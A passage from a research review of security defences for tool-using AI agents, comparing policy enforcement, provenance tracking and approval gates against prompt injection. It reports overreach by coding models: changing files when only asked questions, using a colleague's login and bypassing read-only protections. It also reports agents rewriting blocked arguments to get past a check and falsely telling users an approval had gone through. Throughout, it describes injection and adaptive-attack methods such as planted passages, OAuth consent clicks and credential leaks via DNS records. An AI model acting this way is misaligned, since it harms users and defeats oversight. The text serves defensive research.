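Even a complete and accurate record of origins would not show whether the user wanted an action. If the user asks only for a summary of the web page and a planted passage leads the agent to mail that summary to Ruth, a check on origins would allow the mail because Ruth's address comes from the user's address book. The same check would block Dora's invitation, although the user authorised the use of an address from an untrusted website.

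*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to them, for example from the user to her agent. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. A mailbox appears in both, because the agent needs authority to open it and the messages inside are untrusted content. A decision about a tool call needs both graphs, but a provenance check has only the provenance graph. A policy, a written statement of which calls the agent may make, supplies the delegation graph.

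### Progent's rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value, a text pattern or the length of a list. For the mail to Ruth, the policy could be as follows, where PAGE is the page the user named and RUTH is the address in her address book:

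- `allow read_page when url == PAGE`
- `allow find_contact when name == "Ruth"`
- `allow send_mail when to.length == 1 and to[0] == RUTH`

When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code takes these steps:

1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. It tries the "forbid" rules first, and blocks the call if the conditions of any of them hold.
3. It then tries the "allow" rules, and runs the call if the conditions of any of them hold.
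4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

The mail the user asked for has one recipient, RUTH, so the third rule allows it. The redirected mail also has one recipient, but the address is different and no other rule covers the mail tool, so the code blocks it at step 4. By default, the agent then receives an error message that gives the reason and repeats the user's request, and can still mail Ruth. If the user had asked only for a summary, the policy would contain no rule for the mail tool, and the code would block a mail to Ruth too.

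Progent is a deterministic content check because its verdict depends only on the tool's name and the values of the arguments. It does not record where a value, such as an address, came from. Narisetty and colleagues suggest adding such a record, but they warn that a layer with access only to the inputs and outputs of tools cannot observe how the model turned untrusted text into an argument.

How much a policy stops depends heavily on how strict its rules are. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, built 33 variants of attacks on a simulated environment with 12 tools and counted how many each kind of rule would let through:

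| Kind of rule | Attack variants admitted (of 33) |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the task, plus a limit on where confidential data may go | 1 |

The variants include extra recipients and addresses that resemble a permitted one. In the example, a rule that only required RUTH to be among the recipients would let an attacker add himself to the list, so the rule above also fixes the list's length. The same researchers ran two small open-weight models behind the strictest rules. The larger, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed the attacker's call in 84% of 156 attack episodes, and the attack succeeded in 7.7%. These attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the rules.

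### Changing the rules during a task

Nobody can write a policy by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model write the first one from the user's request and the list of tools. This keeps outside text out of the model's input, but Ruth's address is also missing. The model could allow mail to any recipient and tighten the rule later, but in the running example the agent reads the page before it looks up Ruth's address, so a planted passage could trigger an email while the rule still allows any recipient. Alternatively, the model could leave out the mail tool and add it after the lookup, which would mean widening the policy during the task.

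After each tool call, Progent considers an update:

1. A language model decides whether the call might make a new policy necessary. It receives the request, the tools and the call, but not the result, so text planted in that result cannot influence this decision.
2. If the answer is yes, a language model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, compares the new policy with the old one.

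Let A(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. The new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*),

and Progent then applies it automatically. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes some permissions while adding others. Between approvals, the policies therefore satisfy

A(*P*₀) ⊇ A(*P*₁) ⊇ A(*P*₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. Limiting a loose mail rule to Ruth is a narrowing, while adding a new mail rule is an expansion, whether the new rule names Ruth or the attacker.

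The solver can prove that an update adds permissions, but not that the user would want them. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks her agent to do what an email from Alice says. Alice wants a summary of recent messages posted to Slack, which requires several new permissions. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox, which would require another permission. Both requests arrive in tool results, and whoever approves new permissions has to tell them apart.

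The approver can be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a setting that accepts or refuses every expansion. If the setting accepts every expansion, the policy allows whatever a model concluded after reading untrusted text. The code still applies the rules the same way every time, but the rules now depend on a content check, which an attacker can target with planted text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also notes that adversarial tool results may lead Progent's updates to relax its constraints.

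Human approval can fail if an attacker can cause repeated requests. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer with no rules to back her up, and assumed that she would catch 90% of harmful calls at first. A fully hijacked agent that kept asking got a severe action approved in at least 92.6% of episodes, under every assumption they tried about fatigue. They recommend that code refuse all requests after a fixed number. Progent would produce fewer requests than a system that asks about every call, since only 6% of its updates on AgentDojo were expansions.

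### Policies written from trusted context only

Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian presented in 2025, also generates a policy for each task. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it writes the policy from trusted context only and enforces it deterministically. In the example, the policy writer could receive the user's request and perhaps her address book, but not the web page, so the planted passage could not make the policy more permissive.

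The disadvantage is that the policy can't depend on what the agent learns from untrusted sources. The policy writer could not specify Dora's address in advance, or list the permissions for a to-do list that nobody has read yet, and would have to leave such rules loose or accept that the task will fail. Conseca also requires developers to separate planning from execution, whereas Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools.

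*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) argues that an injection can still affect the model's behaviour in Conseca, because a model has to write and enforce the policy at run time. This objection seems too strong if the policy writer really receives only trusted text. Shi and colleagues object that nothing verifies Conseca's policies deterministically. That is true, but the same applies to Progent's first policy, because the solver checks each update against an earlier policy and the first has none. If the model misreads the request and allows too much at the start, monotonic confinement leaves the excess permissions in place until a later update happens to remove them.

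*Only What You've Signed up For* proposes a system that fixes the policy before the attack begins and enforces it while the model generates its output. Even with sound enforcement, the policy itself may be wrong. When language models selected it, adaptive attacks succeeded in around 10% of banking scenarios, but in none of the other three environments.

### Actions that the task justifies

Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, build their system on a distinction between an action that content suggests and an action that the task justifies. A document can call an outside address an "audit" endpoint, which suggests sending reports there, but the document has no authority to permit it. Qin and colleagues require that

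Execute(*a*) ⇒ Justified(*a* | *g*, *H*),

where *a* is the action, *g* is the user's task together with protected policy, and *H* is everything the agent has observed. Content in *H* may help the agent work out how to do the task, but cannot justify an action by itself.

AIRGuard translates each tool call into a capability, a target, an expected effect and the resource that most influenced the call. It compares these with a record of the agent's authority, which states who granted it, to which agent, for which targets and capabilities, and for how long. A web page or tool result cannot grant authority. The authority for one step may be narrower than that for the whole task, but never wider.

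For the redirected mail, the task authorises the agent to mail Ruth, and the planted passage can't extend that authority to another address. AIRGuard would then respond more strictly, for example by asking the user, running the action in a sandbox or blocking it. For sensitive actions it also estimates how risky the effect would be. This content check can make the response stricter but can't permit an action that the authority record doesn't cover, which avoids the weakness of Progent's automatic expansions. AIRGuard also keeps a log so that it can react to harmful sequences, such as reading a secret and then sending data over the network.

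AIRGuard reduced attack success on AgentTrap, a benchmark of malicious add-ons and helper files, from 36.3% to 5.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.9% to 3.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5. On another benchmark, DTAP-150, the Haiku agent completed 76.0% of legitimate tasks with AIRGuard and 42.0% with MELON. Putting AIRGuard's policy in the prompt without enforcing it helped only modestly. These results support enforcement outside the model, but AIRGuard still has to infer the limits of the user's authority from an ordinary request. If it interprets "share this with the team" too broadly, the rule against widening authority will not correct the error.

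### Intent-to-execution integrity

Rules over tool calls cover only part of what a user would mean by an agent doing as she asked. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, try to define the whole. They compare an agent to a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. A compiler is correct if the instructions do what the source code prescribes. By analogy, an agent is secure if the effects of its actions faithfully reflect the user's intent. They derive four conditions, all of which must hold at once:

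| Condition | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction Integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user | The agent forwards files because an email told it to |
| Data Flow Integrity | Data in a tool call's arguments respects limits based on its source | A report to a teammate includes passwords from a settings file |
| Judgment Integrity | Irrelevant text planted in the data does not change the agent's decisions | A paper that praises itself gets a better review |
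| Tool Integrity | Each tool does only what its interface and documentation declare | An image generator also copies the user's login key |

Instruction Integrity allows delegation. If the user tells the agent to follow a recipe, the recipe's steps count as authorised within the scope of that request. This covers the to-do list in principle, though someone still has to determine the scope.

Judgment Integrity has a formal definition. Let J(*q*, *d*) be the agent's decision for a query *q* about data *d*, and let δ be added text that would not change the correct answer. Then

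J(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = J(*q*, *d*)

must hold for every such δ. The definition is clear, but to test it, someone has to know which additions leave the correct answer unchanged. This is easy for empty praise in a paper and hard for a claim that might be true.

Qu and colleagues argue that the four conditions are sufficient because an agent only reasons about data, constructs calls, and runs tools. An attacker who distorts the reasoning violates Judgment Integrity, one who causes an unwanted call violates Instruction Integrity, and one who puts the wrong data into a call violates Data Flow Integrity. A tool that misbehaves violates Tool Integrity. This argument covers attacks but not ordinary mistakes. An agent that mistakenly sends a report to the legal team instead of the manager may satisfy all four conditions and still fail to do what the user intended.

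Qu and colleagues, who share an author with *Progent*, rate Progent as giving partial Instruction Integrity. It enforces limits on data flow deterministically, but only those that someone has written into the policy. They rate CaMeL as fully enforcing both conditions. That rating describes CaMeL's design but not every version of its code, since Choi and colleagues found dropped labels. Neither system provides Judgment Integrity or Tool Integrity. A rule that allows a tool by name relies on the tool doing what its name suggests, which is a poor assumption for add-ons from strangers. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign that planted over 1,000 malicious skills in OpenClaw's public marketplace.

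### What Progent's authors measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and utility stayed about the same. They also varied who approved the policy:

| Setting | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9 |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5 |
| All updates accepted automatically | 1.0 |
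| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0.0 |

Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it read any outside text. The main result of 1.0% comes from a setting that accepts every expansion. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to imitate a careless user. For the 0.0% result, they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never permit payments to arbitrary recipients.

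The evaluation of Progent left out two attacks that persuade the agent to recommend a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. On ASB, a second benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, so the policy writer had little basis for excluding them. Rules that people wrote with more knowledge of the tools reduced the rate to 0%.

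Shi and colleagues also tested three adaptive attacks, again with every expansion accepted. Two added text that told the policy writer to permit the attack's tools, and the third searched automatically for effective injections. All three raised attack success only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues put the range at roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

### A small independent reproduction

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues, who work at the security company LaunchSafe, repeated part of this test with Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the policy writer. Their study is not peer-reviewed. They used the first eight user tasks in three AgentDojo environments and ran everything three times. Besides the standard attack, they wrote one adaptive attack by hand, which presented the harmful action as a routine step that already had approval. The purpose was to persuade the policy writer to allow it (figures in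 per cent):

| Measure | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Attack success: Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Attack success: workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack success: mean | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Utility under attack: mean | 45.2 | 27.1 | 25.8 |

Progent clearly reduced the success of the standard attack on a much weaker model than GPT-4o. The low figure for the adaptive attack is harder to interpret, because an attack designed for a defence should do at least as well against it as a generic one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the adaptive attack's milder wording made the agent less likely to obey it, regardless of Progent. They did not run this attack against an undefended agent, so the experiment can't show how much of the low figure is due to Progent.

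The numbers are also small. Eight Slack tasks with five attacker goals make 40 cases per run, so the fall from 10.8% to 4.2% is eight fewer successes in 120 attempts over three runs. In banking, the adaptive attack had four more successes in 216 attempts. The results varied little between runs, which shows that the measurement is repeatable. But the runs repeated the same cases at the model's least random setting, so this consistency is little evidence about other attacks. The workspace figures provide no evidence about Progent, because the standard attack never succeeded there even without a defence.

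Narisetty and colleagues did not test Progent against optimised attacks, or against attacks that used only tools the policy already allowed. They accept that their result is consistent with Progent being robust but does not establish it. The twelve content defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong before anyone optimised attacks against them.

The drop in utility is more certain. Utility fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in Slack and from 56.3% to 28.5% in the workspace, but did not change in banking. Progent also needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task. A 7B model probably writes poor policies, so some of the loss in utility may come from the model rather than the method.

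### Less scripted tasks

A policy written at the start works best when the request reveals which steps will follow. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, while all 60 tasks in their own benchmark do. For example, the agent might have to follow a checkout page's instruction to log in before it can complete a purchase. AgentDyn's tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and offer more tools.

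Progent's utility dropped sharply on these tasks. The figures are percentages, and utility is for runs without attacks:

| Model | Utility: no defence | Utility: Progent | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 6.7 | 37.8 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0 | 13.3 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 | 3.3 | 11.9 | 0.5 |

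With GPT-4o, the agent completed four of the 60 tasks instead of 32. Li and colleagues found that the policy writer struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools. The policy writer's mistakes accumulated over a long task until Progent blocked almost every useful tool. CaMeL, which fixes its program in advance, completed no tasks.

Progent blocked so much that its low attack success rates are weak evidence that it is secure. The attack was also fixed. Li and colleagues concentrated on older models because newer ones have probably been trained on that attack, so the losses might be smaller if a current model wrote the policies. They cite Progent under an earlier title, and the version they ran may have handled updates differently from the current one.

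### A later adaptive test

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the attacker with a language model that writes an injection, receives the number of cases in which it worked, considers what kind of defence might be active, and revises the injection, for up to six rounds. The model is not told which defence is in place, so the attack is weaker than an adaptive attack by someone who knows the defence, but closer to what a stranger could do by planting an injection in a web page.

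With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, these attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 7.7% of the time against Progent. The best of four earlier adaptive attacks had reached 5.1% against Progent. PIGuard, a classifier that had stopped every fixed attack, let 28.0% through. Of five defences that had kept fixed attacks to a low rate, Progent was the only one against which the new attacks did no better than the fixed ones. These results are better evidence than the June reproduction, because the attacker did well against other defences and so was not weak. Progent reduced utility by at most seven percentage points in these tests on AgentDojo.

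Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user had left open. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user let outside content determine the action, as with a to-do list, and in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases in the two more specific groups. With Progent, the rate was at most 11% in every group, because for many open tasks the policy writer allowed only tools that read, so an injected payment or email failed however the attacker phrased it. Such a policy would also block any legitimate item on the user's list that requires a payment or an email.

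## Harm that stays within permitted origins and permitted actions

The email to Ruth can do harm even if every label is correct and code enforces every rule. It can pass on something false that the web page's author wrote, even when it goes to the right person, through the tool the user asked for, with a body taken from the page as the policy allows. Fan and colleagues state that PACT does not cover harmful text in a permitted content argument, or a dangerous tool called with trusted constants.

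### Harmful text in a permitted argument

The body of a mail can also disclose something that the user did not mean to send. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes how an attacker can cause this without redirecting anything:

1. The agent receives a legitimate task along with protected information, which it may read but may use only for certain purposes and destinations.
2. The attacker's text claims that an audit, an eligibility check or some other plausible process requires this information.
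3. If the tool has a suitable field, the model may put the information there.
4. The harness receives a valid call that may also complete the user's task.

In the running example, the page could state that every summary about Ruth's project must include the sender's staff number. Ruth would then receive an accurate summary with the number at the end. PACT would allow this under the contract described earlier, because that contract requires little trust for the body. A confidentiality label would block the mail if Ruth were not permitted to read the number. But a colleague may well be permitted to read it, and the label would then allow the mail even if there were no good reason to include the number, because it records only who may read it.

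### Harm through the reader

If the summary is false, Ruth may act on it, for example by cancelling a delivery because she believes the project has ended. The agent's only action was to send the email the user requested. Narisetty and colleagues point out that checks on actions do not protect against this, and that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such attacks from its goals.

*SecPO* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist injections, describes a case in which a user asks an agent to diagnose a simulated patient and an attacker's text changes the diagnosis. A model trained with the earlier Meta SecAlign method reported nonspecific proctitis when the reference diagnosis was internal haemorrhoids. This is one of five chosen examples, so it shows that the harm is possible but not how common it is.

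Provenance can help a little, because an interface could show Ruth that the summary is based on a single web page. She would still have to judge whether the page is accurate.

### A dangerous tool with trusted arguments

Suppose the planted passage leads the agent to delete everything in the folder "Inbox". The folder's name is a constant from the mail program, so it is trusted, and each argument passes PACT's conditions. Only the decision to call the tool came from the page. FIDES can catch this because it also labels the call itself. A policy such as Progent's blocks the deletion if the task gives no reason to allow that tool. It does not block the deletion if the user has asked the agent to tidy her inbox and the policy lets it delete.

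*AGATE* tests a related case in which a user asks an agent to process two refunds if a standing authorisation exists, and otherwise to ask for confirmation. An attacker has planted a file claiming that the user approved such refunds indefinitely. The tool and the orders fit the request, and only the permission is false. When the operator (whoever runs the agent) had declared no tools as allowed in advance, AGATE denied the refund because it does not accept a claim in a file as a grant of permission. If the operator had declared a broad set of tools, the refund tool would already be eligible, so this check would let the call through, leaving only the checks on the data it carries.

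### Steps that are harmful only together

AGATE is designed mainly to stop attacks whose steps each look ordinary. In one example, a maintenance guide tells an agent to read a "deployment check" value from a local file and put it in a DNS record, an entry in the internet's public directory of names. The agent is allowed to do both, but the value is the server's access credential, and whoever controls the domain can now read it.

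AGATE keeps records between calls to connect such steps. When a user approves a call, AGATE stores a grant that covers only that session, that tool and those exact arguments. By default the grant expires after 30 minutes or three uses. Operators can also issue grants in advance, with limits on amounts. If a grant allows refunds of up to $50 each and $200 in total, four refunds of $50 use it up and a fifth needs new approval. AGATE deducts each use before the tool runs, so a call that later fails still counts toward the limit.

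AGATE keeps a separate ledger that groups calls by what they affect. Two writes to the same file count as a repeat even if the text differs, and so do two requests to the same web address. If a repeated call crosses a protected boundary, AGATE requires approval again, even if a grant still covers the call. The ledger records requests, not confirmed results, and keeps about 128 entries per session. It can therefore flag a legitimate repeat and miss two differently written calls that have the same effect.

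AGATE also stores fingerprints of short stretches of text that the agent reads. When a call would send data across a boundary, code compares the outgoing fields with these fingerprints. In the DNS example, this comparison could match the credential to the file if AGATE had registered the file and the operator had not listed the domain as trusted.

The researchers collected 153 records of attack chains:

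| Source | Records |
|---|---|
| Earlier incidents and studies | 76 |
| Tests of how the attack's presentation affects the agent | 49 |
| Attacks added to cover more kinds of harm | 28 |

These records show what agents do without AGATE, so 153 is not the number of attacks it stopped. The records also include attacks that the agents refused. In the tests of how attacks are presented, when the text made the attack's purpose visible, agents carried out 12 of 46 attacks and refused 24. When the text used routine wording, they carried out 23 of 52 and refused nine. The two groups used different scenarios, so wording may not explain the whole difference, but the result is consistent with models having trouble recognising an attack made of ordinary steps.

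There is less evidence about AGATE itself. Agents made the call under study at least once in 2 of 12 business scenarios on a platform where AGATE could block calls, and in all 12 on a platform where it could only flag them. The platforms also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate AGATE's effect. There is no overall detection rate for AGATE to compare with the 71.8% of STAC attack chains that the approval rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged.

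One of the two calls on the blocking platform was a legitimate message. The other was a real failure by an agent that was cleaning up a simulated mailbox and had read a forged approval for permanent deletion. AGATE denied the agent's call because the arguments matched registered text. After the agent rewrote the arguments, they no longer matched, and the deletion call went through.

AGATE also interfered with legitimate work. In six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, it denied at least one call. Five of the eight denials involved legitimate reuse of text, two came from matching file names, and one correctly applied the configured rule. The researchers did not measure how many tasks failed as a result. In a separate fix, they removed four false denials by no longer scanning the agent's descriptions of its own commands.

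These two problems are hard to fix together. Looser matching would catch more rewritten arguments, but it would also block more summaries and edited files, because they resemble their sources. The researchers want AGATE to reach the same verdict no matter how an attacker divides an effect into steps, but they acknowledge that they have not shown that it does. They also note that an advance grant for one recipient can match a call with several recipients, so a grant to email Ruth might also cover an email to both Ruth and the attacker.

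### Tasks in which data should decide

Sometimes the user wants a stranger's text to cause an action. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who tells her agent to read an email and, if it requests a meeting, add the meeting to her calendar. A rule that untrusted text may never influence an action would make this task impossible. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for defences that check actions, because nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made secure.

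Software installation raises the same difficulty. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) studies coding agents that leak private data after following instructions in a project's documentation. Developers intend the agents to follow that documentation, so teaching the agents to distrust it would make them worse at their main function.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) draws much the same boundary as AIRGuard, under which outside content can guide a task but can't authorise a departure from it. The email may supply the meeting's date but may not make the agent delete other appointments. If the date is false, the email is still within this boundary.

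One way to apply the boundary is to limit what the email can decide, as the yes/no answers in FIDES would. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that reviewers must scrutinise such exceptions. A yes or no is also not enough for the calendar, because the agent needs a date and a title. Restricting the date field to dates keeps instructions out of it, but the attacker can still choose the date. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) includes 78 test tasks in which the attacker replaces a legitimate value with another of the required type.

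*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) reports that attacks on argument values succeeded 93.06% of the time without a defence. Its defence, AuthorityFlow, checks whether the evidence supports a value and whether its source is allowed to set that argument for the current request. For example, an email could set the date of a new meeting but not the account that pays for the room. But a false date can pass both checks if the attacker wrote the email that the user wants the agent to use.

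Refusing the task prevents all of this, but the user then has to read the email and enter the meeting herself. This is a serious drawback because most such instructions are legitimate. Li and colleagues make the same point about web pages and emails in general, and add that the drawback often doesn't show up in benchmarks. If a benchmark contains few helpful outside instructions, a defence can look secure simply by holding the agent to its first plan.

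Asking the user to approve actions keeps the task possible, but it depends on her attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These categories overlap. Reports of failures also can't show how often approval prevents harm.

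In a survey before a small user study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three of 16 participants read approval prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. The paper's system, ConLeash, limits each "Always Allow" choice to a specific boundary, such as a particular resource, while the comparison system granted unrestricted use of the tool. This limit reduces the damage from careless approval without requiring users to be more careful.

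Developers also shouldn't treat a history of approvals as evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. It suggests that prompts state whether the user can undo an action, with a stronger warning when the action can't be undone. By that standard, the calendar task probably needs only narrowing, since the user can delete a false meeting. A bank transfer based on an email justifies a prompt that states the payee and the amount.

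### Agents that click the approval button

An approval prompt gives no protection if the agent can answer it. Hossen (2026) studied this in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, using browser agents that act in the user's signed-in session. Websites use the OAuth standard to give other applications access to a user's account without revealing her password to them. The user must first press a button on a consent page, and the website assumes that whoever presses it is the account holder.

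Hossen asked the agents to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page presented an access review as an unfinished step and linked to the consent page. In a second scenario, the user asked for pending setup work, and the page gave an outside address where the service would send the account's billing events. The tests ran on Hossen's own server and used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, neither of which is among the newest models.

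Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs, 53 of which involved approving access on a consent page. They did not attempt it in any of the 92 runs with a harmless note. The consent page was genuine within the test, and clicking is an ordinary action for a browser agent. A rule that permits the website and the click would allow the attack unless it also specifies which access the user wants to grant.

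Seven of ten attacks still succeeded when Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorise an approval. When the pages instead labelled the parties' roles and used standard OAuth wording, only one of ten succeeded under the same instruction. With ten runs each, these rates are imprecise, but the gap is a reason to doubt tests in which the page helps the model identify the attacker.

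Hossen then moved the check to the service. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the task authorises, called the authority envelope. For a consent approval, the envelope names the application and the account. The service compares each request with the envelope and rejects anything outside it. In all 70 attack runs with this check, the agents still sent the request and the service rejected it. All 73 control runs whose task named the action succeeded.

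The gate also caught errors in a single field. In another test, the user authorised access to an account named Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong approval in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in none of its eight. An envelope that named only the application would have let the five wrong approvals through.

These results show that the comparison works with a correct envelope, but not that software can derive one from an ordinary request, because Hossen supplied the envelopes directly or used a program that recognised only two forms of task. The service also has to detect that an agent is acting and receive the envelope through a channel that the agent's pages cannot influence. The gate also makes more work for users. If a user asks the agent to complete whatever setup a guide lists, the envelope is empty, and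 the service rejects even a legitimate address until the user restates the task to include that address.

The attack could also continue through the agent's final answer to the user. In 49 of the 53 consent runs in which the gate rejected the request, the agent told the user to approve the access herself. In two more, it wrongly said that the access had been approved. A user who followed the advice would approve the access as the real account holder, so the harm would occur even though the gate had stopped the agent. Hossen therefore recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user.

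### Overreach with no attacker

Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody has planted anything. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had experienced agents doing more than they were asked while staying within the permissions the practitioners had set. Lim and Neo (2026) measured this in three coding models in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through, then had a language model write the user's messages and the tools' results as each session continued.

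When the simulated user only asked questions, Kimi K3 changed files in 31% of sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6%. The models used a colleague's login details in 1% to 6% of sessions where their own had failed. When a file was read-only, they got around the protection in 87% to 94% of sessions. A model might reasonably think the read-only setting was a mistake, so Lim and Neo repeated that test with a written rule against changing such files. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra never broke the rule, but Kimi K3 broke it in 13 of 100 sessions.

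A language model judged the results, and a person checked ten of its verdicts for each scenario. The person agreed with all the decidable verdicts about login details and read-only files, but with only seven of the ten about questions. The disagreements were over edits to comments and documents, which the judge had been instructed to count as overreach. The highest rates come from scenarios designed to tempt the models. About seven in ten sessions received the lowest score for overreach on a broader scale from 1 to 10.

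Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a standard for when an agent may carry out a request. Every request relies on claims. "Mail the summary to Ruth" assumes that the address book has only one Ruth whom the user could mean. An action is licensed if every claim behind it is in at least one of these states:

- **Settled:** what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true.
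- **Resolved:** the agent asked about the claim, and the user answered in favour of the action or explicitly authorised it as it stands.
- **Disclosed:** the agent told the user about the doubt while she could still undo the action.

Let σ be the set of situations that could have produced the agent's observations, and let *c* be the set of situations in which a claim is true. The claim is settled if σ ⊆ *c*. If the address book returns only the first match, σ includes situations with one Ruth and situations with two, so the claim remains open. The agent then has to look further, ask, or, if the action is reversible, disclose the doubt in time.

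Zhao and colleagues tested this with requests such as cancelling a flight for a named person when two reservations matched the name equally well. They varied how much the search revealed. The table gives the share of runs in which agents carried out the irreversible action without asking. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents (%) | Newest models (%) |
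|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80 | 96–100 |
| The first of two, with no sign of another | 79 | 93–100 |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3–14 |
| The first of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84 | 38–81 |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54 | 0 |
| Both records | 20 | 0 |

When the search count included a second record, the newest models always looked it up and then never acted. Many earlier agents acted anyway, even though they could report the count when asked. When nothing indicated a second record, even the newest models behaved as if there were only one. This last case is another mediation gap, because the agent could not observe that the second record existed.

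A false statement by the user had a different effect. In another set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and said it was empty, but it contained one item. Among 27 earlier agents that usually acted when the statement was true, those shown an item count deleted the folder or took a similar action in 28% of runs, and those shown a full listing did so in 29%. Without the user's statement, the rates were 67% and 69%. The statement apparently gave the agents something to check.

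The researchers also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to τ-bench, the benchmark with simulated customers. When the lookup returned the other customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. When the lookup listed both customers, the earlier agents changed the wrong account in about 4% of conversations but revealed the other customer's data in 30%. When the lookup required the customer's street before returning an account, neither harm occurred, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. This safeguard requires the customer to know the street and tell the truth, so a real service would also need to verify who is asking.

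Disclosure was rare even when it would have been enough. In a test of 13 earlier agents, the researchers made the action reversible and provided a tool to undo it. Twelve agents acted after the search had counted a second record, and 11 of those 12 told the user in at most half of those runs.

Provenance records only part of the information this standard requires. A label can show that Ruth's address came from the address book, but settling the claim also requires knowing whether the lookup returned every match, which the label doesn't show. A record of approvals can show that the user clicked "yes", but not that the agent had told her about the second Ruth. To establish disclosure, a check has to examine the agent's message and determine whether the user could still undo the action when she received it.

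The standard also assumes that the user has requested an action. An agent can use it to decide when to check which Ruth the user means, but it does not directly cover a coding agent that edits a file in response to a question. Checking that edit requires a rule about what the user's request authorises, even if every value in the edit comes from her own files.

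## Combining rules, origins and model judges

A rule can fix the recipient of the mail to Ruth but can't determine whether the summary is honest. An LLM judge can assess the summary, but text that an attacker wrote for the judge may mislead it. The benefit of adding the judge depends on whether it misses the same actions as the rule, and the safety of the combination under attack depends on what a misled judge can permit.

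### Whether two checks miss the same actions

The usual argument for stacking checks is that their miss rates multiply, which is true only if their errors are independent. In that case, two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss 1%. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether the errors are independent.

The test used 1,119 labelled agent actions, including 560 that a check should block. The rule layer compared each action with 174 text patterns and came from AgentTrust, a system that Yang also developed. Four LLM judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, separately evaluated the same actions.

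Yang then converted each result into a number of equivalent independent layers,

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*,

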